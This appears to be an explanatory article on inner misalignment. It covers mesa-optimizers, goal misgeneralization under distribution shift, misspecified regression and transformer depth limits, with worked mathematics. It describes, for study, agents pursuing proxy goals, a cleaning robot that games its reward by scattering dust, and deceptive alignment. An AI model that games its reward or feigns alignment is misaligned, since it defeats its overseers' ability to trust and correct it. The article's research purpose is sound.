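# How learned heuristics cause inner misalignment under distribution shift

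## What inner misalignment means and how a heuristic can cause it

Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the objective used to train a machine learning model and what the trained model pursues or computes. The mismatch can stay hidden while the model's inputs resemble its training data, then appear when the inputs change. One cause is a learned heuristic, a rule that gives good answers on the training data without computing what the objective rewards in general.

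The usual illustration is a thought experiment from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). An agent learns to navigate mazes by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a numerical reward. It gets 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in its training mazes happens to be red. In a new maze where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors, the trained agent may walk to a blue door, walk just as skilfully to a red object, or do neither and get lost.

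The reward for doors is the training objective, which is the reward that training optimizes, or the loss for models that learn from labelled examples. Some papers call it the base objective. The model class is the set of functions that the agent's architecture can represent, here every way of navigating that some setting of the network's weights would produce. The training distribution is the population of red-door mazes that supplies the training examples. The switch to blue doors is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those the agent meets later. Being a door is the core feature because it defines the right answer before and after the shift. The heuristic, "go to the red thing", relies on redness, a shortcut feature that predicts the right answer in training but doesn't help define it.

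### Outer and inner misalignment

Outer misalignment occurs when the training objective fails to capture what the designer wants. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching doors, but the designer wanted it to leave the building, and some of the doors open onto closets. An agent that walks into a closet still collects full reward, so the fault lies in the reward. Inner misalignment occurs when the objective is right but the agent departs from it, as when the designer did want the agent to reach doors and it walks to a red vase instead.

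Policy documents draw much the same line under other names. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "goal misspecification" for a goal that is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. It uses "goal misgeneralisation" for wrong general lessons from the training data, as with a game-playing agent that ignored a coin once researchers had moved it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces misalignment to a specification that is either incorrect or underspecified, where "underspecified" means that several goals fit the training data and come apart on new data. (Statisticians use "misspecification" for something else: the case in which no function in the model class equals the target function. Below, the word has only that statistical sense. A model class can be misspecified while the reward is flawless.)

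Richard Ngo's essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* turns the distinction into a test of behaviour. Take a policy (an agent's rule for choosing actions) that scores well in training, move it to a new environment without retraining it, and watch. In the maze there are four possibilities:

- The agent blunders about. Its competence did not survive the shift.
- The agent walks to a door of the kind the designer had in mind.
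- The agent walks competently into a closet, which the original reward function would still score as 1. The failure is outer.
- The agent walks competently to a red vase, which the original reward function would score as 0. The failure is inner.

The test requires someone to apply the old reward function in the new environment. This is easy in the maze, because "1 for a door" clearly applies to a blue door. Ngo concedes that after a large shift there may be many reasonable ways to extend a reward function, even for human evaluators, which blurs the line between outer and inner misalignment. The essay then classifies the failure by its main cause, as outer if incorrect training rewards were mainly responsible and inner if inductive biases were. An inductive bias is a tendency of the architecture and training method to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. One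 could try to measure responsibility by asking how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the failure. Ngo presents this as a rough classification, since rewards and biases both contribute to everything a policy does.

### The narrow and the broad usage

Hubinger and colleagues defined the inner alignment problem more narrowly than the maze suggests. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for the ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. The definition depends on the system's internal structure, not on its results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the search was done by its designer and not by the cap. A trained model that does run such a search is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses in the search is its mesa-objective.

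Training then has two layers. On the simplifying assumption that the model plans perfectly for its own objective, Hubinger and colleagues write them as

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big).$$

The left-hand expression selects the weights $\theta$ by how well the resulting policy $\pi_\theta$ scores on the training objective $O_{\text{base}}$. The mesa-objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$ affects this selection only through the policy it produces. Training never compares the two objectives directly, so it can select any mesa-objective whose policy scores well on the training data. In the narrow usage, inner misalignment is a mismatch between $O_{\text{mesa}}$ and $O_{\text{base}}$.

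A mesa-optimizer is robustly aligned if the two objectives agree across distributions, and pseudo-aligned if they agree on past training data but not reliably beyond it. An agent that plans routes to red things is pseudo-aligned in the red-door mazes. The 2019 paper's other examples are mostly cleaning robots. One robot's objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor, which keeps floors clean until the robot can scatter the dust and sweep again. Another aims to minimize the amount of stuff in existence, and cleans only because it wrongly models cleaning as destroying dirt, so it would stop cleaning if that error were corrected.

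Hubinger's 2020 follow-up post, *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, reserves "inner alignment" for mesa-optimizers and calls the general case "objective robustness". An agent has objective robustness if the objective one would infer from its behaviour is aligned with its training objective. A model that runs no search can have objective robustness, but the term "inner alignment" does not apply to it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still follows this usage. It treats goal misgeneralization and a learned optimizer with a divergent objective as separate routes to a bad goal, and uses "inner" only for the optimizer.

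The broad usage does not require search. Ngo's test, for example, considers only behaviour. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) also follows the broad usage, treating goal misgeneralization as the form the inner alignment problem takes. Hubinger has moved toward this usage too. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he describes inner alignment as the problem of ensuring that models do not generalize in misaligned ways. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) falls between the narrow and broad usages. It ties inner alignment to internally represented goals but includes goals that a network holds implicitly in its weights and activations.

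From here on, "inner misalignment" has its broad meaning, which is any competent pursuit of a target other than the training objective, with or without internal search. The narrow meaning is close to unusable for studying heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues themselves thought that, for many models of 2019, training would generally favour a network of highly tuned heuristics over a mesa-optimizer. Under the narrow meaning, such a network could walk past every blue door it met and still not count as inner misaligned.

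People who reject the broad usage still have a decent case. If "inner misalignment" covers every failure with a wrong target, "inner" no longer identifies anything inside the model, and readers may suspect hidden search behind failures that need none. The danger also differs, because a mesa-optimizer, unlike a fixed rule about redness, can work out new and extreme ways to serve its objective in situations that training never covered. And crediting a bundle of heuristics with a "target" could be empty, since any system, even a bottle cap, maximizes the objective of doing exactly what it does.

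### Two agents with the same training score

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem without assuming anything about search. Training aims to learn a function $f^*: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$ from inputs to outputs. For the maze agent, this function maps what the agent has observed to its next move. The architecture defines a family of functions, one $f_\theta$ for each parameter setting $\theta$, and training selects among them by their score $s(f_\theta, \mathcal{D}_{\text{train}})$ on the training data. Misgeneralization can occur when two settings, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, both score well on $\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}$ but produce different behavior on the test data $\mathcal{D}_{\text{test}}$.

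Let $\theta_1$ be an agent that walks to the nearest door and $\theta_2$ one that walks to the nearest red thing. In the training mazes, every door is red and nothing else is, so the two agents take the same steps and earn the same reward. When the doors are blue and there are red vases, $\theta_1$ earns a reward of 1 and $\theta_2$ earns 0. Which agent training produces depends on inductive biases and on chance, such as the random initial values of the weights.

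Hubinger and colleagues (2019) call the underlying difficulty unidentifiability, meaning that the training environment does not contain enough information to single out one objective. A reward of 1 for reaching a door and a reward of 1 for reaching something red agree on every training maze, as would a reward for any other property that the doors, and only the doors, share there. Because many objectives fit and only one is intended, they infer that most mesa-optimizers that do well in training will be pseudo-aligned. This counting argument is weaker than it looks, because training does not draw at random from the objectives that fit. An inductive bias could favour the intended objective, or could make pseudo-alignment more likely than the count suggests.

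The same ambiguity occurs in applied machine learning. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The researchers found such pipelines in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and medical genomics, and showed that their predictors could behave very differently in deployment. The held-out data did not reveal the difference because it came from the same domain as the training data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) states that a training objective estimated on in-domain data, by definition, leaves performance on other data underspecified. The paper measures underspecification by the number of ways to fit the data that lead to different predictions on other data.

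Sometimes the data contain the missing information, but training doesn't use it. Hubinger and colleagues describe a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. Nothing else turns on the lamp, and the reward depends only on the light. An agent that maximizes button presses and an agent that maximizes lamplight will both press as often as they can. An observer could tell that the reward comes from the lamp because it arrives with the light, not with the press. But training selects agents by their output, which is the same for both.

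### Losing competence and changing target

An agent that fails to generalize may lose its skills, or it may keep them and pursue the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues show both failures in a single agent. They trained it in a simulated 3D world to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes, with positive reward for the correct next sphere and negative reward for a wrong one. A partner bot took the correct route, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around obstacles and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe its past reward. Because it kept its skills, it did worse than if it had done nothing or moved at random,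 which would usually have earned 0 or 1.

Shah and colleagues say goal misgeneralization occurs when three conditions hold in the test setting. The model is capable of the intended task, its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal, and its behaviour is consistent with some other goal. They provisionally count a model as capable if it would need only a little prompting or fine-tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. The model need not represent any goal internally. For their own examples, they also require a non-trivial task on which the model scores close to the optimum. This only partly addresses the bottle-cap worry, because someone must still decide which tasks are non-trivial. As a commenter on Ngo's essay noted, every policy is optimal under some reward function, so we can call an agent competent only if we already have a set of reasonable targets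 in mind.

The difference between incompetence and a wrong target matters to engineers because the usual fix for incompetence can make the effects of a wrong target worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers an agent that plans with two learned parts: a transition model $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a reward model $p(r_t \mid s_t)$, which scores the states the agent expects to reach. A better transition model should help the agent make fewer mistakes. But if the reward model scores redness instead of doors, a better transition model gets the agent to the red vase sooner.

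### How the heuristic gets in

Training might produce the red-seeking agent because the network could not represent "door", or because it could but "red" was easier to learn. These two causes tend to affect the training error differently.

Suppose the training mazes are modified so that each holds one red object and one blue object. One of the two is a door, and in nine mazes out of ten it is the red one. A network that detects colour but not shape cannot identify the exceptions. Its best policy is to go to the red object, which fails in a tenth of the mazes however long training runs. This is misspecification, and when it arises in a mesa-optimizer, it falls under Hubinger and colleagues' category of approximate alignment. A network that also detects shape can avoid all errors by going to the door, and failures in the mazes where the door is blue push training toward that policy.

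In the original mazes, every door is red, so the network that detects shape can score perfectly by using either shape or colour. If colour is easier to find, training can settle on the colour rule, because that rule makes no errors for training to correct.

So leftover training error suggests that the model class is too weak, and zero training error followed by failure after the shift suggests that the network learned an easier heuristic. Neither sign is conclusive. A model class too weak for the target function can still fit a narrow training distribution, so the colour-only network also scores perfectly when every door is red. Error can also remain because the labels are noisy or training ended early. A better check is to add mazes in which colour and shape disagree and train for longer. The colour-only network's error will stay above zero, while the other network's error could reach zero.

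*A misalignment taxonomy*, a 2026 forum post, sorts inner misalignment into five kinds by cause, three of which are relevant to heuristics. In underfit misalignment, the AI fails to follow the objective even on the training distribution, and the post suggests a larger model and more training. The colour-only network in the modified mazes fits this description, but so would a capable network that was trained too briefly. In overfit misalignment, the AI's capabilities carry over to new situations but its goals do not, for what the post calls prosaic reasons. The suggested remedies include more training examples and a smaller model, so a developer who mistook one kind for the other could change the model's size in the wrong direction.

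The original maze is an example of perfect-correlate misalignment, in which the AI pursues a feature that perfectly correlated with the objective in training instead of the objective itself. Training on more mazes with red doors would not help, because pursuing redness would succeed in all of them. According to the post, there is some hope that inductive biases steer training away from such correlates, but nobody can rigorously show this for a given correlate and training method.

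In the discussion under the post, one commenter argued that a further category, in which the training gradient is itself biased, should count as outer misalignment because it is an error of specification. The reply was that any failure to generalize can be described as a failure to specify the right training regimen, and that it makes more sense to ask which two things fail to match. On this view, misalignment is outer if the objective does not match the intention and inner if the AI does not match the objective.

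## When the model class cannot represent the right function

A network that detects colour but not shape cannot learn to walk to doors, however long it trains. Statisticians have analysed this kind of failure in a simpler setting, where a model predicts a number from an input. The inputs change between training and use, but the correct answer for each input stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift ("covariate" is their word for an input). Liu and Guo (2025), in *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression*, give the example of hospitals that serve different populations but diagnose any given patient by the same criteria.

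Let $f^*(x)$ be the correct prediction at input $x$, defined as the average label for that input. Covariate shift changes the input density from $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ to $p_{\text{test}}(x)$ but leaves $f^*$ unchanged, so a model equal to $f^*$ would still predict correctly after the shift. A misspecified class contains no such model, so training can only produce an approximation, which depends on where the training inputs lie.

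### A line fitted to a curve

Let $f^*(x) = x^2$, let the training inputs spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and let the model class contain only straight lines $ax + b$. Least squares, the standard method, selects the line with the smallest mean squared error:

$$\min_{a,b} \int_0^1 (x^2 - ax - b)^2 \, dx.$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to $b$ and $a$ to zero gives $\tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{a}{2} - b = 0$ and $\tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{a}{3} - \tfrac{b}{2} = 0$, so $a = 1$ and $b = -\tfrac{1}{6}$. The line $x - \tfrac{1}{6}$ has a mean squared error of 1/180, or about 0.006, so it would look like a good fit if tested only on fresh inputs between 0 and 1.

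Now the inputs move to the interval from 2 to 3. At $x = 3$ the right answer is 9, but the line gives about 2.8. Its mean squared error over the new interval is about 17.3, roughly 3,100 times the training error. Refitting the line on this interval gives $5x - \tfrac{37}{6}$, which brings the error back to 1/180. No single line approximates the curve this well on both intervals.

More data from [0, 1] doesn't help. With a small, noisy sample the fitted line varies around $x - \tfrac{1}{6}$. As the sample grows, the fit converges to that line and its error on [2, 3] converges to 17.3. Enlarging the class to the quadratics $ax^2 + bx + c$ solves the problem because they include $x^2$ itself. The best quadratic on [0, 1] has zero error on both intervals, even though the training data contain nothing from the second.

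The line $3x - 1$ is a tolerable compromise. It is never more than 1 away from $x^2$ on either interval, and its mean squared error is about 0.37 on each. Someone who expected the shift might well prefer it. Fitting by least squares on [0, 1] does not produce this line, because its mean squared error there is 66 times that of $x - \tfrac{1}{6}$.

Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2023), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, state that if the model class contains $f^*$, the same parameters minimize expected squared error on the training and test distributions. If it doesn't, the minimizing parameters can differ, and a model fitted to the training distribution may then do badly on the test distribution.

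*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically for a wide range of model classes. Least squares returns the member of the class nearest to $f^*$, with distance measured by squared error averaged over the training inputs. Changing the inputs changes these distances, so a different member can become the nearest. But if $f^*$ belongs to the class, its distance from itself is zero whatever the inputs, so no other member can be nearer.

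### Reweighting the training data

The result goes back to Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), which also supplied a remedy. Multiply the loss on each training example by the density ratio $w(x) = p_{\text{test}}(x) / p_{\text{train}}(x)$, so that inputs which will be common after the shift count for more. Then

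$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(y - f(x))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[w(x)\,(y - f(x))^2\big],$$

and minimizing the weighted error on training data amounts to minimizing the ordinary error on test data. Shimodaira showed that this ratio is the optimal weight for a misspecified model as the sample grows. For a class that contains the truth, equal weights are optimal. With a moderate sample the best choice lies somewhere in between.

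Suppose a linear model is fitted to $x^2$ on training inputs spread evenly over [0, 3], but the inputs in deployment are spread evenly over only [2, 3]. Ordinary least squares returns $3x - \tfrac{3}{2}$, which has a mean squared error of 0.45 on [2, 3]. The ratio of deployment density to training density is 3 on that interval and 0 elsewhere, so least squares weighted by this ratio ignores two thirds of the data. It returns $5x - \tfrac{37}{6}$, which reduces the error on [2, 3] to 1/180 but has an error of 17.3 on [0, 1]. Weighting moves a misspecified model's errors to inputs that matter less, but it can't remove them.

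Weighting also needs the training and test inputs to overlap. In the original example, training covers only [0, 1], so there are no examples from [2, 3] to weight. It also requires knowing the density ratio or estimating it from unlabelled test inputs. Kato and colleagues point out that errors in the estimated ratio bias the fitted parameters, and they correct for this by adding a separate, flexible estimate of $f^*$. As data accumulate, their method finds the best fit for the test distribution if the estimate of either the ratio or $f^*$ is sound. This helps a hospital that already has its new patients' records, but it is little use to a developer worried about situations nobody has sampled.

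### How a small misfit grows

Straight lines are a crude class, and even the compromise line is sometimes off by 1. A better class might contain a function that is almost right everywhere, but training would not necessarily find such a function.

Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, proved that least squares need not do so. They suppose that the learner has no information about the test distribution, which an adversary may choose. Their assumptions are:

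- The correct answer $f^*(x)$ is the same in training and test.
- The density ratio never exceeds a finite number $C$. If $C = 25$, no input becomes more than 25 times as common after the shift.
- The model class $\mathcal{F}$ contains a function $\bar{f}$ with $|\bar{f}(x) - f^*(x)| \le \varepsilon$ at every input $x$.
- Labels and predictions lie between −1 and 1, and $\mathcal{F}$ is finite. (This one is for convenience, and they expect that it could be relaxed.)

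The result depends mostly on the third assumption. Because the bound holds at each input and not just on average, $\bar{f}$ has a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon^2$ on any distribution.

Let $R_{\text{train}}(f)$ and $R_{\text{test}}(f)$ be the mean squared distance between $f$ and $f^*$ on the two distributions. With unlimited data, least squares returns the function $\hat{f}$ with the smallest $R_{\text{train}}$, so $R_{\text{train}}(\hat{f}) \le R_{\text{train}}(\bar{f}) \le \varepsilon^2$. No input becomes more than $C$ times as common, and therefore

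$$R_{\text{test}}(\hat{f}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\,\big(\hat{f}(x) - f^*(x)\big)^2\right] \le C\varepsilon^2.$$

A guarantee that holds with probability $1 - \delta$ from $n$ examples has a further term proportional to $C \log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)/n$. This term shrinks as $n$ grows, but $C\varepsilon^2$ does not.

Amortila and colleagues construct a case that comes arbitrarily close to this bound, even though the error of $\bar{f}$ itself never exceeds $\varepsilon^2$. Training inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and every label is a fair coin flip between 0 and 1, so $f^*(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}$ throughout. After the shift, inputs are uniform on the small interval $[0, 1/C]$. The class contains only $\bar{f}$, which predicts $\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$ everywhere, and $f_{\text{bad}}$, which predicts $\tfrac{1}{2} + \zeta$ inside the small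 interval and exactly $\tfrac{1}{2}$ outside it. In training, $\bar{f}$ has error $\varepsilon^2$ and $f_{\text{bad}}$ has error $\zeta^2/C$, so least squares selects $f_{\text{bad}}$ whenever $\zeta < \sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. After the shift, every input lies in the small interval, so the error of $f_{\text{bad}}$ is $\zeta^2$, which can be arbitrarily close to $C\varepsilon^2$.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $C = 25$, the small interval is [0, 0.04]. The function $\bar{f}$ predicts 0.6 everywhere. Setting $\zeta = 0.5$ makes $f_{\text{bad}}$ predict 0.5 on 96% of training inputs and 1 on the other 4%.

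| Function | Training error | Error after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| $\bar{f}$ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| $f_{\text{bad}}$ | 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01 | 0.25 |

The two functions have the same training error. When $\zeta$ drops to 0.49, $f_{\text{bad}}$ has the lower training error, at 0.0096, and a test error of 0.24.

Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification. A slight error everywhere and a large error on rare inputs can give the same mean squared error, and a distribution shift can make those rare inputs common. More training data from the same distribution would only make the choice of $f_{\text{bad}}$ more certain.

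The example is contrived, because the class has two members and the test distribution falls exactly where one of them is flawed. It proves that amplification can happen under least squares, but the paper leaves open how often it does in practice.

Two obvious repairs fail even here. The first is to let training blend the two functions instead of choosing between them. At the tie, the best blend weights them equally, and its test error is $\tfrac{1}{4}(\sqrt{C} + 1)^2 \varepsilon^2$, which still grows with $C$. In the numerical example this error is 0.09, which is better than 0.25. The second repair is to minimize the largest error instead of the average, but this can select the wrong prediction when labels are noisy. If a label is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, the right prediction is 1/4, which misses a label of 1 by 3/4. A prediction of 1/2 never misses by more than 1/2, so the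 method selects it instead.

### Disagreement-based regression

In the example, $f_{\text{bad}}$ wins because it is slightly better on 96% of the training inputs. Amortila and colleagues remove that advantage by comparing functions only where they differ substantially. Their method is called disagreement-based regression. For two functions $f$ and $g$, let $S(f,g)$ be the set of training examples on which their predictions differ by at least a threshold $\tau$, and let $e_i(f)$ be the squared error of $f$ on example $i$. The shortfall of $f$ against $g$ is

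$$\Delta(f,g) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \in S(f,g)} \big[e_i(f) - e_i(g)\big].$$

For each candidate $f$, the method finds the alternative $g$ that outperforms it by the most, the one with the largest $\Delta(f,g)$. It then selects the candidate whose largest shortfall is smallest.

With $\zeta = 0.49$ and $\tau = 3\varepsilon = 0.3$, the predictions on 96% of the inputs are 0.5 and 0.6, which are too close for the method to count those inputs. On the other 4%, the predictions are 0.99 and 0.6, and $f_{\text{bad}}$ has an error of 0.24, compared with 0.01 for $\bar{f}$. So the method selects $\bar{f}$.

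For the general case they prove that, with $\tau = 3\varepsilon$ and high probability,

$$R_{\text{test}}(\hat{f}) \le 17\varepsilon^2 + O\!\left(C\,\frac{\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

Prediction errors smaller than $4\varepsilon$ contribute at most $16\varepsilon^2$. Larger errors add at most $\varepsilon^2$, plus a term that vanishes as data accumulate. The density ratio now multiplies only this vanishing term, but the combined factor of 17 on $\varepsilon^2$ is still sizeable. In the numerical example, the new guarantee is 0.17, compared with 0.25 for least squares. With unlimited data, the new guarantee is better only when $C$ exceeds 17. A variant of the analysis lowers the factor to 10 but needs more data.

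The method requires no knowledge of the test distribution, but it does need a threshold matched to $\varepsilon$, which an extension chooses from the data. It also requires the class to contain $\bar{f}$. If we assume only that some member of the class has small average error over the training inputs, no method that returns a member of the class can always avoid amplification, because the class might contain only $f_{\text{bad}}$.

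As published, disagreement-based regression doesn't appear to be computationally tractable, because leaving out the inputs where two functions nearly agree makes the objective neither smooth nor convex. For now, it is mainly useful as a proof that the training data contains the information needed to avoid amplification and that least squares fails to use it.

### From regression to goals

The line $x - \tfrac{1}{6}$ makes inaccurate predictions on [2, 3], but it isn't competently pursuing a wrong target. Misspecification leads to inner misalignment when an agent's architecture can't represent the right choice of target but can represent everything needed to reach the target the agent does choose.

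The colour-only agent fits this description. Suppose it moves from the modified mazes to a building where every door is blue. Mazes with a blue door were a tenth of its training and are now all it encounters, so $C = 10$. Its failure rate rises exactly tenfold, from 10% to 100%, while it walks to the red object as skilfully as before. An agent that chose an object at random would fail half the time in both places, but training does not select that policy because it does worse on the training distribution. Least squares does not select the line $3x - 1$ for the same reason.

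Hubinger and colleagues describe a related category, approximate alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer's objective matches the training objective except for an error that arises because the network has to represent the objective internally. If the network can't represent the objective exactly, even the best possible training leaves some of this error. They also expect approximate alignment to be more common when an exact representation is possible but difficult.

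They therefore argue that more model capacity, meaning a larger set of algorithms that training can find, makes approximate alignment less likely. It also makes training more likely to produce a mesa-optimizer in the first place, so they call a large capacity potentially "both a blessing and a curse". They add that its effect on other kinds of pseudo-alignment is unclear, including deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to behave as if it were aligned without being so.

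Misspecification amplification suggests by analogy, but does not prove, that approximate alignment is dangerous. A mesa-objective that is nearly right on average could be badly wrong in rare states, and a distribution shift could take the agent there. The analogy between regression and goals is imperfect in two ways. First, least squares fits a function directly to labels, whereas training never compares a mesa-objective with the reward state by state, so the mesa-objective may not be the nearest approximation the network can represent. Second, test inputs in regression come from outside, while a planner partly chooses its own. An agent that maximizes a slightly wrong objective will tend to seek out states that score too high under that objective, and can cause a distribution shift itself. Because of this second difference, the regression result probably understates the danger.

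Some guarantees about prediction can be extended rigorously to agents that act on their predictions. Amortila and colleagues also study offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed log of past actions and rewards. The agent uses regression to estimate the long-run value of each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Acting this way may lead it to states that are rare in the log. The constant $C$ here is the largest factor by which any policy the class can produce would visit some state and action more often than the log does, so it accounts for shifts that the agent itself causes. With a standard algorithm, the guarantee on reward lost to misspecification scales as $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma < 1$ is the discount on later rewards. Using disagreement-based regression instead reduces it to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.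 Under a weaker condition on what the log covers, existing lower bounds imply that amplification is unavoidable. These results concern only lost reward and don't establish whether the agent loses it by mistake or by pursuing a different goal.

### Whether large models escape the problem

These problems may not matter for modern networks. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) opens by arguing that large models are so expressive that the setting becomes "approximately" well-specified, meaning that the model class nearly contains the true function. The paper then proves that in the exactly well-specified case, under some regularity conditions and with enough data, no algorithm improves on the worst-case test error of maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. Maximum likelihood selects the parameters that make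 the training labels most probable, and it is the same as least squares when the noise is Gaussian.

That error is proportional, up to a logarithmic factor, to

$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\, \mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n}.$$

The matrices are Fisher information matrices. $\mathcal{I}_S$ measures how precisely the training inputs determine the parameters, and $\mathcal{I}_T$ measures how much errors in the parameters matter on the test inputs. For a quadratic fitted on [0, 1], the trace is 3 if the test inputs come from the same interval and 3,171 if they come from [2, 3]. The shifted case therefore needs about a thousand times as much data for the same accuracy, but the error still falls as $1/n$. With labels whose noise has variance 1, a million examples bring the quadratic's mean squared error on [2, 3] down to about 0.003, while the straight line's error stays at 17.3. The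 theorem also doesn't need a bounded density ratio, so it can apply to two intervals that don't overlap.

Ge and colleagues also prove that, when the model class is misspecified, there are cases where maximum likelihood never converges to the best fit for the test distribution but the weighted version does.

Other evidence suggests that capacity helps. Gogolashvili and colleagues argue that adding parameters brings a misspecified class closer to a well-specified one, which would explain why larger models often withstand covariate shift better. They also describe a 2019 experiment by Byrd and Lipton in which weighting the training data affected a deep network early in training, but mattered less and less once the network had separated the two classes. We would expect roughly this from a model that can fit all its training examples without trading some off against others.

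I find the argument from size fairly convincing for plain prediction, but the step from "approximately" to exactly well-specified hides a good deal.

If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a tenth of its previous value, and $C = 2{,}500$, then $C\varepsilon^2$ is again 0.25. Greater capacity protects against the worst case only if $\varepsilon^2$ falls faster than the density ratio rises. A ratio of 2,500 means that a type of input that made up one in 2,500 training examples becomes the only type the model receives, which is plausible for a system that people use in ways its developers never sampled.

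Very flexible classes can be misspecified too. Gogolashvili and colleagues give the example of a class of smooth functions when the true function has a jump. They prove that for such classes, too, the unweighted fit converges to the best approximation for the training inputs, not the test inputs. In more recent work, Liu and Guo study targets that lie outside a flexible class but that its members can approximate arbitrarily closely. With suitable weights, the fitted function still converges to the truth, which no weighting could achieve with a class of straight lines. The rate depends on how irregular the target is and how severe the shift is. However, choosing the weights again requires knowledge of the test distribution.

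The regularity conditions in the well-specified theorem matter even more for inner misalignment. Suppose an agent scores each object as $a \cdot \text{shape} + b \cdot \text{redness}$, where "shape" is 1 for a door and "redness" is 1 for a red object. The class contains the right function, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. If every door in training is red and nothing else is, the data determine only the sum $a + b$, so the matrix $\mathcal{I}_S$ has no inverse and the theorem doesn't apply. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the parameters are identifiable and leave the unidentifiable case to future work. They do treat one model in which $\beta$ and $-\beta$ fit equally well, but both make the same prediction for every input, so it doesn't matter which one training finds. In the door example, values of $a$ and $b$ with the same sum can give different predictions for a red object that isn't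 a door, and the values training finds can depend on which feature is easier for the network to extract.

Misspecification is probably not the usual reason that large networks learn a wrong target. It remains a good explanation for small models, for models with restricted inputs or architectures, and for failures in rare situations where a misfit that is slight overall is concentrated. Even a model class with many parameters may not contain the desired function, because a network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a limited number of sequential computational steps before producing an output.

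## When a network has too few steps to run the right procedure

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models, has a fixed number of layers regardless of input length. But some tasks seem to need more steps as the input gets longer. Suppose a light is off and someone presses its switch a hundred times. The obvious way to tell whether the light ends up on is to update the answer after each press. A network with twelve layers can't use a separate layer for each press, however wide the layers are, so it needs a different method or it will get some answers wrong.

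### Layers, steps and automata

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the architecture from scratch. The network converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. Every layer updates all of these lists in two steps. An attention step adds to each list a weighted average of information from multiple positions, which in a language model include only the current and earlier ones. A feed-forward step then transforms each list separately. Because a layer handles all positions at once, the number of layers, called the network's depth, limits how many steps can follow one another before the output.

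A recurrent network, by contrast, works through its input one token at a time and carries a hidden state forward, so a hundred tokens give it a hundred successive steps. This suits it to imitating a finite-state automaton, a simple machine with a fixed list of possible states. The automaton reads symbols in order, and a rule $\delta$ gives its next state from its current state and the next symbol:

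$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t).$$

The light is an automaton with two states, on and off. The symbol 1 means pressing the switch and 0 means leaving it alone. The light is on whenever the number of 1s so far is odd, so tracking it means computing the parity of the 1s. A Rubik's Cube is also an automaton, with far more states and one symbol for each turn of a face.

### Simulating an automaton with few layers

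*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) examines how few layers a transformer needs to give the automaton's correct state at every position, for every sequence of length $T$. The paper calls a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than $T$. This kind of computational shortcut differs from a shortcut feature because it can be right on every input. The paper also requires the layers to be reasonably narrow, since a huge layer could store the answer to every possible sequence.

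"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" first proves that every automaton has a shortcut of depth $O(\log T)$ for inputs of length $T$, so doubling the input length adds only a fixed number of layers. The shortcut combines transitions instead of tracking states. Each symbol corresponds to a table that lists the next state for every current state. For a light switch, the table for a press maps "off" to "on" and "on" to "off". Two symbols in a row also correspond to a single table, which the network can compute without knowing the state in which the pair begins. It can therefore merge neighbouring tables in pairs, then merge the pairs into fours, and so on. Merging 128 symbols takes seven rounds, and merging 256 takes eight.

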